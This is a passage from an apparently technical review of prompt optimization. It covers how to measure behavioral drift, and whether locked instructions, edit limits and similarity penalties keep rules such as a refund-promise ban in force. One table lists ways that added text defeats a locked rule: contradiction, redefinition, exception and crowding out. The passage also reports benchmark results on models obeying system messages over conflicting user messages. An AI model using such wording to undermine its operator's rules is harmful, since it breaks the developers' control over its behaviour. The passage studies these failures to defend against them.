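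Some of the disagreement between judges comes from the question they are asked. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), models differed widely in how similar they rated a sentence and its negation. Whether a change would pass a fixed cutoff could depend on the judge, even among models from one company. A sentence and its negation share a subject but make opposite claims, so it is unclear how similar they should be rated. A team can avoid this ambiguity by asking whether a particular requirement still holds instead of requesting a similarity rating.

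### When meaning does not determine behavior

Two older studies gave reasons to doubt an assumption behind textual measures, that what a prompt means determines what the model does. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, had models decide whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 prompt templates, of which some described the task properly, some described a different task, and some inserted an irrelevant remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes. They gave most of the models 4 to 256 labeled examples to learn from.

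Models learned as fast with the irrelevant templates as with the proper ones. Some misleading templates also worked well, although every model did significantly better with proper templates than with at least one kind of misleading template. The labeled examples could have taught the task without the instruction, so the result applies less directly to a prompt used without examples. But even without examples, several models trained to follow instructions did about as well with misleading templates as with proper ones.

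Current models are more likely to act on a bad instruction. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), five coding models were given diagnoses of faulty programs. They did worse with incorrect diagnoses than when they worked out the problem themselves, even though they overwhelmingly identified those diagnoses as wrong when asked separately to assess them.

Models can miss small changes to a familiar task. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, altered 50 programming exercises by swapping a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min," and gave them to six leading models of the time. Only 54% of the resulting programs failed the original exercise's tests, so nearly half still solved the old problem. The 54% is a rough estimate of how often the models adapted, because some programs were simply wrong (the models also failed 8% to 15% of the unaltered exercises) and some altered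 exercises may have remained compatible with the old tests. Hiding a descriptive function name made the models less likely to return the old solution, which suggests that they had been matching the exercise to a familiar one instead of following its exact wording.

Ismailov and Asanova also checked which textual measures predicted a change in the code. For the one-word swaps, a composite of embedding differences, word overlap and an entailment classifier's output was higher on average for edits that left the code unchanged. By itself, the distance between the two prompts' embeddings was higher for edits that changed the code, so combining textual measures doesn't guarantee a better predictor.

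The opposite failure occurs when behavior changes although the meaning hasn't. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only formatting, such as spacing, capitalization and the punctuation after a label. They defined the spread of a model's accuracy $m$ over equivalent formats $p_1,\dots,p_n$ as

$$\max_i m(p_i)-\min_i m(p_i).$$

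With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest reported difference was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

Later work traced much of this sensitivity to scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 wordings of each prompt. Under the usual automatic scoring, the standard deviation in accuracy across wordings was 28 points for Gemma-2, a small open model, on a set of science questions. It fell to half a point when a language model judged whether each answer was correct. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) likewise found that accuracy differences in 140,000 outputs from four models depended strongly on whether software could extract an answer.

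Averages can stay stable while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 300 questions, and for 27% of the questions at least one of the 12 wordings changed whether the answer was correct. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports a larger effect, in which changing only the character that separates examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points.

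*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four paraphrases of instructions that told a model how to grade other models' work. The paraphrases had an average embedding similarity of 0.93, and people rated pairs of them 76 out of 100 on whether they called for the same task, but the model's verdicts agreed poorly across the four wordings. Both human raters and embedding similarity would have passed these rewrites, so only comparing the outputs could have revealed the difference.

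### Behavioral distance

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, compare prompts by the outputs they produce. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much one probability distribution differs from another. A prompt for a product also has to handle many inputs, so we can average their measure over inputs $x$. With $p_0$ as the reference prompt and $q(y\mid p,x)$ as the probability of reply $y$, the behavioral distance is

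$$D(p_0,p)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid p_0,x)}\big[\log q(y\mid p_0,x)-\log q(y\mid p,x)\big].$$

A team can estimate the distance between the reference prompt and the optimized prompt by generating replies with the reference prompt, computing each reply's log probability under both prompts, and averaging the difference. The distance is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is zero only when the two prompts give the same probabilities for every reply.

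Melamed and colleagues used this measure to search for prompts that behave like a given original. For each of 100 prompts, they generated 100 replies with Vicuna, a small open model, and adjusted the words of a new prompt to make those replies as probable as possible. They also had GPT-4 reconstruct each original prompt from its replies. For "Describe the star formation process," GPT-4 proposed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which was 16.3 nats from the original. The search found a string of word fragments ending in "of stars efect" that was 4.4 nats away. When the search started from GPT-4's suggestion, it produced a prompt closer to the original than that suggestion in 92 of the 100 cases.

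The garbled prompts also worked on other models, including some that were not used in the search. GPT-4's replies to 62 of the 100 prompts earned the top rating for faithfulness. Behavioral distance therefore does not measure whether a person could read or maintain the prompt. Conversely, most readers would accept GPT-4's question about stars as a paraphrase, even though it changes the distribution of replies considerably.

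For detecting drift, the main weakness of KL divergence is that it measures the size of a change and not its importance. Suppose a rewrite raises the share of replies that make a forbidden promise from 1% to 10%, with the same rates in every chat. Treating each reply simply as a promise or not, the divergence is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.10}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.90}\approx 0.07.$$

If another rewrite raises the share of replies that open with a friendly greeting from 50% to 95%, the same calculation gives 0.83 nats, almost 12 times as much.

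| Change in the replies | Divergence, averaging over the reference prompt's replies | Divergence, averaging over the new prompt's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden promises rise from 1% to 10% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Friendly greetings rise from 50% to 95% | 0.83 | 0.49 |

The second column of figures reverses the roles of the two prompts, which changes the result because KL divergence isn't symmetric. The greeting still has the larger divergence, but the direction matters for behavior that used to be very rare. If promises rise from 1 in 10,000 replies to 1 in 10, the divergence is 0.10 nats in the usual direction and 0.60 in the reverse, which is more than the greeting's 0.49. The usual direction uses samples from the old prompt, so a new kind of reply affects the result only by making the old replies less probable. A team concerned about newly introduced behavior should therefore compute both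 directions.

A total distance also doesn't show which change produced it. A distance of 0.83 nats could come entirely from greetings, or from forbidden promises rising from 1% to 59%. Real replies also differ in many other ways, and these differences can only add to the distance that a single feature produces.

Computing KL divergence requires the model's probabilities, which a team that uses a commercial service may not have. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, work from the replies alone. Their aim was to detect stolen prompts, which raises a similar question about whether two differently worded prompts do the same job. For each of eight tasks, they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase that stood in for a stolen copy, and a prompt for a different task in the same field. They averaged the embeddings of three replies to each question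 and calculated

$$\delta = \cos(\mu_{\text{original}},\mu_{\text{suspect}})-\cos(\mu_{\text{original}},\mu_{\text{unrelated}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding under each prompt. Subtracting the second term removes the similarity that any two answers to the same question share.

Chen and colleagues report results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true copy scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.876 when the same model ran all the prompts. In a separate test on six tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, the AUC stayed at 0.889 or higher even after complete rewrites of the copied prompt, so the measure tolerates changes in wording that edit distance could not handle.

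The measure based on output embeddings tolerates changes of style less well. Adding one sentence that called for a formal tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short answers, but made no real difference on a broad test of knowledge. Output embeddings can have the same problem as KL divergence: a superficial change can affect the result more than the prompt's purpose does.

The choice of questions also matters, because the model gives many of them a standard answer under almost any prompt, and including those hides real differences. Chen and colleagues ranked questions by how much the replies differed between the original and the unrelated prompt. Keeping only the questions with the largest differences raised the AUC on new questions from 0.878 to 0.980 in one test. On the refund desk, a customer's demand for a definite answer would reveal much more than a question about where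 to find the returns form.

### Violation rates

The direct way to find out whether a requirement $r$ still works is to measure its violation rate. For $n$ test inputs with replies $y_1,\dots,y_n$, this is

$$v_r(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ breaks } r\,].$$

Unlike KL divergence, the rate of early promises does not depend on how often replies open with a greeting. But measuring it requires someone to list the requirement, choose inputs that could lead to a violation, and recognize violations reliably. Code can count words or check a citation, but deciding whether "This looks eligible" is a promise takes a person or a model judge. The rate also doesn't cover requirements that nobody listed. Behavioral distance can help there by identifying inputs whose replies have changed for no obvious reason.

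*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* compares the two prompts input by input. A new violation is a case that satisfied the requirement under the initial prompt and breaks it under the optimized one, and a repair is the reverse. The net regression rate is the number of new violations minus the number of repairs, divided by the number of cases. It equals the optimized prompt's violation rate minus the initial prompt's. Counting new violations and repairs separately gives more information, because different counts can produce the same net rate. The promising rewrite's increase of 35 points, for example, could come from 36 new violations and one repair, or from 35 new violations and no repairs.

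The counts also need a baseline for chance. Running the initial prompt twice produced new violations in at most 0.7% of cases, so larger changes were unlikely to be noise. *Learning from Prompt itself* measures drift without such a baseline, as the share of previously solved examples that the new prompt gets wrong. This measure counts only losses, so random variation alone can register as drift. If replies vary at random and the model has a 90% chance of solving any example on any run, an unchanged prompt would show 10% drift on average, which is also the level at which the method stops optimizing.

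Violation rates can mislead when one failure triggers several others. In the preregistered analysis, GEPA's prompts raised violations of a citation rule by 22 points on the multi-step question-answering task, and MIPROv2's raised them by 42. If the software could not find the required JSON object in a reply, it counted the reply as breaking every rule about content. Of the 1,110 new citation violations across the three optimizers, 1,092 came from replies without that object, which were the parsing failures under the 200-token limit described earlier. Among inputs where the software could read both replies, citation violations fell by about 2 points, so the optimizers hadn't made the model worse at citing.

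Searching the prompt for a rule can't replace counting violations. In the same experiment, the key phrase of each requirement remained in the prompt in 61 of 63 cases, but violations increased in 27 of those 61. The check was a simple text search, so it couldn't detect when the optimizer had kept a phrase but contradicted it elsewhere.

### Testing a measure with planted changes

A drift measure needs testing too, for example by making changes whose effects are already known and checking whether the measure ranks them correctly. *SLS-Bench* (2026) does this for model judges that grade summaries of computer incidents. A language model reworded 90 reference summaries without changing their meaning, then wrote other versions that changed the substance but kept the wording and structure as far as possible. The judges gave the reworded summaries an average of 0.99 out of 1 and the altered ones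 0.17. Edit distance gets this distinction wrong on the refund sentence.

Subtler changes are harder to catch. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two model judges on edited restaurant reviews that people had already labeled. The judges rejected 84% of the edits that had failed to produce the intended meaning, but also half of the edits that people considered correct. In a separate test with planted errors, they accepted between 52% and 88% of minor changes of fact, although the acceptance rule deliberately tolerated small differences and some of the planted changes were trivial. In a prompt, changing "before a person approves it" to "before a person reviews it" could look equally minor and still allow the assistant to promise refunds that the reviewer has refused.

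Similar tests exist for other measures. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares the effect of harmless added words with that of negations, and finds that some embedding models don't distinguish between the two. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates such tests for model judges by generating edits that should change a verdict, and paraphrases and layout changes that should not.

None of these benchmarks uses long prompts with many requirements, and there seems to be no established one that does. A suitable test would take real prompts and delete, reverse, weaken or reword one requirement at a time. It would need harmful and harmless edits at both high and low word overlap, since *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* shows that overlap can easily distort the result. The people responsible for each task would then judge which versions they could accept. The test would also have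 to run every version and record its violation rates, because the grading prompts in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* looked equivalent to people and still produced different verdicts.

The AUC would be a natural summary. It is the probability that a measure places a randomly chosen harmful edit farther from the reference than a randomly chosen harmless one. On the two edits of the refund sentence, edit distance has an AUC of 0. A team could run a small version of this test on its own prompt before relying on any measure. A good result would not guarantee that the measure works on an optimizer's output, because planted edits are simpler than real candidates, which may lose one clause while gaining pages of useful instructions.

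## Does locking the original instruction keep it in force?

Locked text is any part of a prompt that the optimizer is not allowed to change. Some methods enforce the lock with code, while others only ask a language model to leave the text alone. If the refund desk uses code to lock "Do not promise a refund before a person approves it," that sentence will appear in every candidate prompt, even if a version without it would score higher.

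### Ways to lock part of a prompt

The strictest method stores the prompt as separate blocks. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) gives each block a set of permitted versions, and a frozen block has only one, its original text. A language model proposes changes to the other blocks, and ordinary code joins all the blocks into a prompt. The model never rewrites the frozen text, so it can't accidentally paraphrase the original instruction.

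*Symbolic Prompt Program Search* (2024) describes SAMMO, a system that treats a prompt as a small program built from parts. It searches for new prompts only by applying operators, each of which makes a particular kind of change, so a developer could protect a part by leaving out any operator that would alter it.

Another option is to keep all the instructions and let the optimizer choose only the worked examples. BFS-RS, a DSPy optimizer, works this way.

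If an optimizer rewrites the whole prompt, a program can compare each candidate with a stored copy of the locked text, then either reject any candidate that changed it or paste the original back in. The pasted text may contradict the rest of the candidate, which the optimizer wrote to fit its own version of the text.

Other methods limit which parts of a prompt should be edited but don't enforce the limit. In *Local Prompt Optimization*, Jain and Chowdhary (2025) ask a language model to mark the words that need changing, at most five per mark, and then rewrite the prompt. No program checks that the unmarked words stay the same. In one example, the model marked everything in "Let's think step by step" except "Let's," and the final prompt ran to 19 words. A developer can instead specify the editable part, such as the instructions for one tool in a prompt that covers several, but the model could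 still change text outside it.

*Modular Prompt Optimization* (Sharma and Henley, 2026) divides a prompt into five sections (role, context, task details, constraints and output format). One model suggests improvements to each section separately, and a further step merges overlapping instructions. The method can change the text under the five headings but not the headings themselves. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) similarly divides a prompt into four segments. On the refund desk, a method like Sharma and Henley's would always keep a constraints section, but the ban might not stay in it.

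### What confined editing does to scores

Confined editing often scores higher than free rewriting on ordinary benchmarks. Jain and Chowdhary added their marking step to three existing optimizers, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.5 points on two sets of arithmetic word problems and 2.3 points on a broad collection of reasoning tasks. An internal prompt of about 8,000 tokens for choosing the right tool for each request improved by 6%. Some prompts overfitted, scoring close to 99% on the examples used to develop them.

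Sharma and Henley compared their method, which edits a prompt section by section, with TextGrad, which can revise the whole prompt. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, their method raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 75.0% to 79.1%. TextGrad raised it to 75.6%. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, their method raised accuracy from 57.2% to 61.5%, while TextGrad lowered it to 56.4%.

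The advantage depends on the model. *MoPrO-SD* (2026) compared editing a prompt by module with the standard method of editing the whole prompt, on the task of detecting whether a text supports or opposes something. Editing by module scored 0.05 to 3.49 points higher with four of five models and 0.85 points lower with the fifth. The modular version ran for ten rounds and the whole-prompt version for five, which may explain some of the difference.

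Results for tuning only the examples are also mixed. In published GPT-3.5 Turbo results that Acharya and colleagues collected, BFS-RS scored 87.5% on ARC-Challenge and MIPROv2 without worked examples scored 82.8%. On grade-school math problems, BFS-RS scored 74.3% and MIPROv2 scored 77.3%.

SPLICE, the block-based optimizer, froze the output format and edited the other four blocks of a prompt for competition mathematics. The optimized prompt scored 64.4% with GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with 59.3% for GEPA's. The two optimizers also search differently, so we can't tell whether freezing caused the higher score. All of these results measure task accuracy, which can improve even if the model ignores a locked rule.

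### A frozen rule that lost much of its effect

Acharya and colleagues tested whether a locked rule keeps working, using one that resembles the refund ban. They prompted Gemma 3 27B, an open model, to sort short review snippets by sentiment. They added a seven-clause contract that included a business rule to refer any snippet mentioning "film" or "movie" to a person instead of classifying it. The rule applied to about 26% of snippets. The optimizer's score counted every referral as a wrong answer, so breaking the rule raised the score, as promising refunds early does on the refund desk.

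They ran the same optimizer three times under each of four conditions, which differed only in what the optimizer could do to the contract. They then tested the final prompts on 2,210 new snippets and gave credit for correct referrals.

| What the optimizer could do to the contract | Score it optimized | Accuracy with credit for referrals | Rule followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the text was frozen | 49.3 | 58.5 | 66.8% |
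| Edit it, despite an instruction not to | 58.9 | 40.2 | 1.4% |
| Edit it as part of one large block | 59.4 | 41.6 | 0.1% |
| Edit it as separate blocks | 59.8 | 41.4 | 0.0% |

Before optimization, the model violated the rule in 3.5% of the cases it covered. After optimization with the rule's text frozen, the violation rate rose to 33.2%, even though only the text around the rule had changed. The experiment doesn't show which of the new sentences weakened the rule.

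Freezing the contract still prevented an almost total loss of compliance. Asking the rewriting model to leave the contract alone was a poor substitute. None of the 408 candidates in that condition deleted the rule, but 297 reworded it, and the model almost never followed the rule when given the selected prompts. Other methods that limit edits only by asking the rewriting model may fail in the same way.

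The contract's other clauses covered safety, the output format and the input to a tool. Obeying them did not lower the score, and no candidate in any condition changed them. So rules did not erode by accident in runs of this length, and the lock made a difference only for the rule that lowered the score when obeyed. But a team often won't know which of its rules lower the score, which is a good reason to lock all the important ones.

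The experiment used one task, one model and a deliberately severe conflict, so the 30-point fall does not estimate what would happen to an ordinary prompt. It does show that locking a rule guarantees that its wording stays the same, but not that the model will keep following it.

### Four ways to defeat a locked rule

Suppose the refund desk locks all three sentences of its seed prompt and lets the optimizer add text after them. Each of the hypothetical additions below could lead the assistant to promise refunds early, even though the locked text still forbids it.

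| Problem | Text the optimizer adds | Reply this could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "When a request meets the policy's conditions, confirm that the refund is on its way." | "Your refund is on its way." |
| Redefinition | "A promise is a written guarantee of payment by a stated date." | "You'll get your money back." |
| Exception | "Orders under $50 do not need approval." | "Your $30 refund is confirmed." |
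| Crowding out | Four pages of advice on tone, speed and customer satisfaction | Any of these, in some chats |

The contradiction is the easiest to find, because a model can't follow both sentences when a request qualifies and nobody has approved it. An automatic check could still miss it, since an entailment test for whether the prompt forbids early promises may pass on the locked sentence alone.

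The redefinition of "promise" is so narrow that almost nothing the assistant says to a customer would qualify. It still looks like a useful clarification because the shop's manager and its lawyer already disagree about what counts as a promise, so the prompt needs a definition.

An exception that looks minor can exempt most of the cases a rule was meant to cover. If 80 of every 100 refund requests concern orders under $50, an exception for those orders leaves the ban applying to only 20 requests. Exceptions for regular customers or damaged goods could reduce that number further, and each might seem reasonable by itself.

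Crowding out can happen even if every line of the added advice is harmless. The ban would be one instruction among a hundred, most of which encourage the assistant to satisfy the customer. A reviewer who read the additions one at a time would miss the problem.

### Which of two conflicting instructions a model follows

The effect of a contradiction depends partly on which message each instruction is in. Software usually sends a model the developer's instructions in a system message and the customer's words in a user message. Some companies train their models to prioritize the system message when the two conflict.

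Models from 2024 gave system messages only weak priority over user messages. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 100 writing tasks, using six pairs of incompatible requirements such as "at least 300 words" and "less than 50 words." One requirement went in the system message and the other in the user message. The models met a single requirement 75% to 91% of the time. When two conflicted, they met only the system message's requirement in 9.6% to 45.8% of responses on average. GPT-4o did so in 40.8%, less often than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

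Clearer wording made Claude 3.5 Sonnet follow the system message more often. It did so 20% of the time in the basic setup, 44% when the prompt stated which requirement took priority, and 77% when the prompt also labeled the requirements "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2". The models also had tendencies that could override the intended priority. All six, for example, favored lowercase text over capitals. Which of two contradictory instructions prevails may therefore depend on what the model tends to do anyway.

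Newer models are much better at following the system message when a user message conflicts with it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 such conflicts, and on average they upheld the system message's rule 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 did so 98.3% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, and Qwen 3 235B, an open model, 60.4%. The conflicts and scoring differ from those in *Control Illusion*, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is probably too large for the choice of test to explain. Training on such conflicts accounts for at least some of the improvement. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-5 Mini to handle them, and its average result across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

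Models still break some rules much more often than others. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. Strengthening a rule, partly by adding an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on the 99 situations tested both ways. Also adding a scripted refusal lowered the figure to 85.0%. To pass, a response then had to include that refusal, so the drop doesn't mean that models broke the original rule more often.

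These results provide little evidence about a locked rule in its most common position, the system message. In the film-review experiment, the locked rule and the optimized text were parts of the same prompt and had equal priority, so training a model to follow the system message first would not have resolved the conflict between them.

### Following many instructions at once

Tests with many instructions give some idea of how serious crowding out might be. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When all 500 words were required, the best model included 68%. The models tended to follow earlier instructions more often, which is a reason to put locked text near the start.

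This limit has risen quickly. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, reran the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Current models included all 500 words, so Arize made the lists longer. GPT 5.5 generally included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of a 5,000-word list, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of a 2,000-word list.

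An instruction to include a word is easy to follow because it rarely conflicts with other instructions. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) used a more varied set of 10 to 160 rules on length, paragraphs, required and forbidden words, and exact openings and endings. With 80 rules, none of the five models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, produced a response that satisfied them all.

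A perfect response is a demanding standard. If a model followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy all of them in only

$$0.95^{80} \approx 1.7\%$$

of responses. Eliav's result is therefore compatible with fairly good compliance on each rule. Together, the tests suggest that current models can keep track of a long prompt but will still break some of its rules when there are dozens to satisfy. They don't predict which rules will fail. Nor do they include an optimizer that selects the added text because it makes a particular rule fail.

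### What a lock costs

A lock gives up whatever score the optimizer could have gained by changing the locked text. Acharya and colleagues derive an upper limit on this loss. Let $p_{\text{free}}$ be the best prompt when every block is editable, and $p_{\text{locked}}$ the best when some are frozen. Write $p_0[i\to v]$ for the seed with block $i$ replaced by version $v$. If changes to the frozen blocks bring diminishing returns, then

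$$\hat{J}(p_{\text{free}})-\hat{J}(p_{\text{locked}})\;\le\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{i\,\text{frozen}}\max_v\Big[\hat{J}(p_0[i\to v])-\hat{J}(p_0)\Big].$$

$\gamma$ is smaller when edits to several blocks raise the score more together than separately. On the refund desk, the promising rewrite replaced only the ban and raised the score by 13 points. If no other replacement does better and $\gamma$ is 1, locking the ban lowers the achievable score by at most 13 points. Nobody has a way to estimate $\gamma$ for a real prompt, so the formula is mainly useful for explaining why locking sacrifices little when no rewrite of the locked text would raise the score much.

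The loss is also measured in the optimized score, which may be the wrong thing to protect. In the film-review experiment, freezing the contract lowered that score by 10.5 points compared with editing it as separate blocks, but raised accuracy by 17.1 points when correct referrals were given credit.

Locking a mistaken instruction can prevent useful changes. In the multi-step question-answering experiment described earlier, accuracy rose when the optimized prompts led the model to write out its reasoning, which broke the JSON-only format rule. A lock that fully enforced that rule would have blocked much of the gain. It would be better for a person to revise the rule, perhaps by adding a field for the reasoning, and then lock the new version. Teams that use locks therefore need someone with the authority to change the locked text.

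Locking a vague rule leaves its meaning open. The shop's manager and its lawyer disagree about what "promise" means, and locking the word leaves the optimizer to settle on a definition in the editable text, where selection favors whichever one raises the score.

### Choosing what to lock and where to put it

One response is to lock only the requirements and leave the rest of the prompt editable. The film-review experiment suggests that this can be done with little loss of accuracy. On snippets the business rule didn't cover, accuracy was about 55.5% with the requirements locked and 56.2% with them editable. But the editable text can still weaken the locked rule, as it did in this experiment.

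Locking everything except the worked examples leaves less room for this, but an example can also teach the assistant to break a rule. If the refund desk collects examples from chats that customers marked as solved, some will show the assistant promising money before anyone has approved it.

The shop could also write a rule that is harder to undermine before locking it: "Do not promise a refund before a member of our staff approves it. Telling customers that they will receive money counts as a promise. These rules override all other instructions in this prompt, including any definitions or exceptions." This wording addresses contradiction, redefinition and exceptions. Stronger wording helped in *IH-Benchmark*, and explicit labels helped in *Control Illusion*, which suggests that this rule would help too. But those tests used conflicts written in advance, whereas an optimizer tries many wordings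 and keeps the ones that score best. If breaking the rule still raises the score, the optimizer may find text that defeats the stronger version too.

Recent models are trained to favor higher-priority messages over lower-priority ones, and moving the locked rule to a higher-priority message would make use of that training. If a provider offers separate system, developer and user levels, the shop could put the ban at the highest level it controls and the optimized text one level below. If only system and user messages are available, the optimized text would share the user level with the customer's own words, and a customer could override the optimized text more easily.

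The benefit would also depend on the model. When Eliav moved a list of 160 rules between the user and system messages, the system message worked better for two models and worse for two others, and placement made no difference for the fifth. Priority helps only when a model recognizes a conflict. A lower-ranking message that defines "promise" narrowly doesn't openly contradict a system message that forbids promises, so a model could follow the order of priority and still tell the customer that the money is coming.

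## Do edit limits and similarity penalties preserve meaning?

A lock protects chosen sentences but lets the rest of the prompt change. A team can also restrict how much the rest changes, hoping that keeping the text close to the reference prompt will also preserve the meaning. A hard limit rejects any candidate that differs too much from the reference, whatever its score. A penalty allows the candidate but lowers its score based on how much it differs.

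### How a penalty trades score against change

Let $\hat{J}(p)$ be the score of a prompt $p$, $p_0$ the reference prompt, and $D(p,p_0)$ the distance between the two. Under a hard limit $\delta$, the optimizer picks the highest score among candidates with $D(p,p_0)\le\delta$. Under a penalty, it picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$\hat{J}(p)-\lambda\,D(p,p_0), \qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

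The number $\lambda$ sets how many points of score are deducted per unit of distance. *Align-Pro* (2025), which trains a model to rewrite prompts while penalizing its departure from an initial version of itself, describes the two extremes. As $\lambda$ grows without bound, optimization stops, and as it approaches zero, only the score affects the result. *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation* (2026) uses an intermediate design, with no penalty within a set radius of the starting prompt and a steadily rising one beyond it, although its prompts are lists of numbers, not text.

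Either method works only as well as its distance. Suppose a reversed instruction scores 0.85 at distance 0.2, and a faithful paraphrase scores 0.82 at distance 0.9. (The scores are invented, but the distances are the word-level ones for the two versions of the refund ban discussed earlier.) The reversal's lead under the penalty is

$$(0.85-0.2\lambda)-(0.82-0.9\lambda)=0.03+0.7\lambda,$$

which is positive for every $\lambda$ of zero or more. A stronger penalty only widens the lead. A hard limit has the problem described earlier: it can't admit the paraphrase without the reversal, which then wins on score.

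Swapping one method for the other can't fix this. If a penalty selects a candidate at distance $d$, no candidate within $d$ has a higher score, since the penalty would have selected that one instead. A hard limit set at $d$ would therefore choose the same candidate or one tied with it. A better distance measure would help. If it put the reversal at 0.9 and the paraphrase at 0.1, the paraphrase would win for any $\lambda$ above 0.0375.

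On the refund desk, no value of $\lambda$ makes the optimizer choose the clarifying rewrite, which is the one the shop would want. That rewrite gains 6 points over the seed with 26 word edits, while the rewrite that promises refunds gains 13 points with 23. The optimizer therefore chooses the rewrite that promises refunds when $\lambda$ is below about 0.57 points per word and keeps the seed when $\lambda$ is higher.

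### Optimizers that limit edits

The easiest way to limit edits is to tell the rewriting model how much it may change. Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, tried this while developing PE2, an optimizer in which a language model inspects a prompt's failures and writes a revision. They tested limits of 5, 10 and 15 changed words, as well as no limit. The best of these four settings raised validation accuracy from 92.0% to 95.0% on one set of arithmetic word problems and left it at 68.0% on another. Because "no limit" was one of the options, choosing the best setting was unlikely to lower accuracy. The researchers left the limit out of the final PE2, partly because models have trouble following exact word counts.

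Another of their results suggests that a word limit might not have kept the task intact. The task was addition in base 8, where 5 + 6 is 13, and PE2 had to infer this from examples. It started from "Add the two numbers given as input to get the output." After three steps, the prompt instructed the model to add normally, then add 2 if both numbers were below 50 and 22 otherwise. That rule gives the right answer only for some sums. But prompts with such shortcuts averaged 37% on test problems, while optimized prompts that explicitly specified base 8 reached 28%. The rewrite takes about 40 word edits, so a limit of 15 words per step would have allowed it over three steps.

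Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, shrank the limit over time. They borrowed the idea from the training of neural networks, where large early adjustments and small late ones help the search settle. Their optimizer, GPO, states how many words of the current prompt the rewriting model may change, and lowers that number along a cosine curve to about a fifth of its initial value. They compared several schedules on four reasoning tasks, with these average accuracies:

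| Rewriting model, task model | No limit | Fixed limit | Shrinking limit | Shrinking limit with a slow start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B | 42.6 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4, Llama 2 7B | 43.2 | 43.7 | 45.0 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 66.4 |

The shrinking limit gained between 1.1 and 1.8 points over no limit. When the limit also started low and rose during the first 5% of steps (last column), the whole gain disappeared in every row. Either the first step or two matter a great deal, or results vary between runs by about as much as the limit helped.

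Both groups wanted to keep the search from overshooting good prompts, and both measured only task performance. Tang and colleagues print intermediate prompts that show some of what a word limit permits. On grade-school math, the seed prompt "Let's think step by step" became "Plan your steps carefully" after one step, keeping none of its five words. By step 12 it was a 34-word appeal for thoroughness. On a word-sorting task, the prompt at step 9 ended with "disregarding case sensitivity," and the one at step 12 ended with "while considering both uppercase and lowercase letters," which a model could read as the opposite instruction.

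Singhal and colleagues made the request in more general terms. In both versions of their optimizer, they asked the rewriting model to keep the core task exactly the same, and in one they also asked for minimal changes. The judge described earlier still flagged many of the optimizer's prompts, so a team can't rely on such a request alone.

Newer optimizers cap the number of edits instead of asking a model to limit its changes. *SkillOpt* (2026) optimizes skills, which are written procedures that an agent loads for a task. A model ranks the proposed edits by expected usefulness, and the optimizer applies only the top few, usually fewer over time. The stated reason for the cap is that unlimited rewrites can erase useful rules, which is closer to a concern about fidelity than about a smooth search. But in one of its two modes, the selected suggestions guide a rewrite of the whole skill, so a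 few suggestions can still change much of the text.

*DUET* (2026) optimizes two agents, one that solves problems and one that grades the solutions. It counts each unbroken run of changed text as one edit and lowers the budget from four edits to two during optimization. A revision slightly over budget passes. One further over gets a retry, and if it still has more than twice the permitted edits, the optimizer keeps the old version. But the number of runs doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Once the budget is two, deleting "Do not" from the refund prompt would count as one edit and pass, while the clarifying rewrite would trigger a retry because it inserts text in three places.

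### When a long prompt collapses

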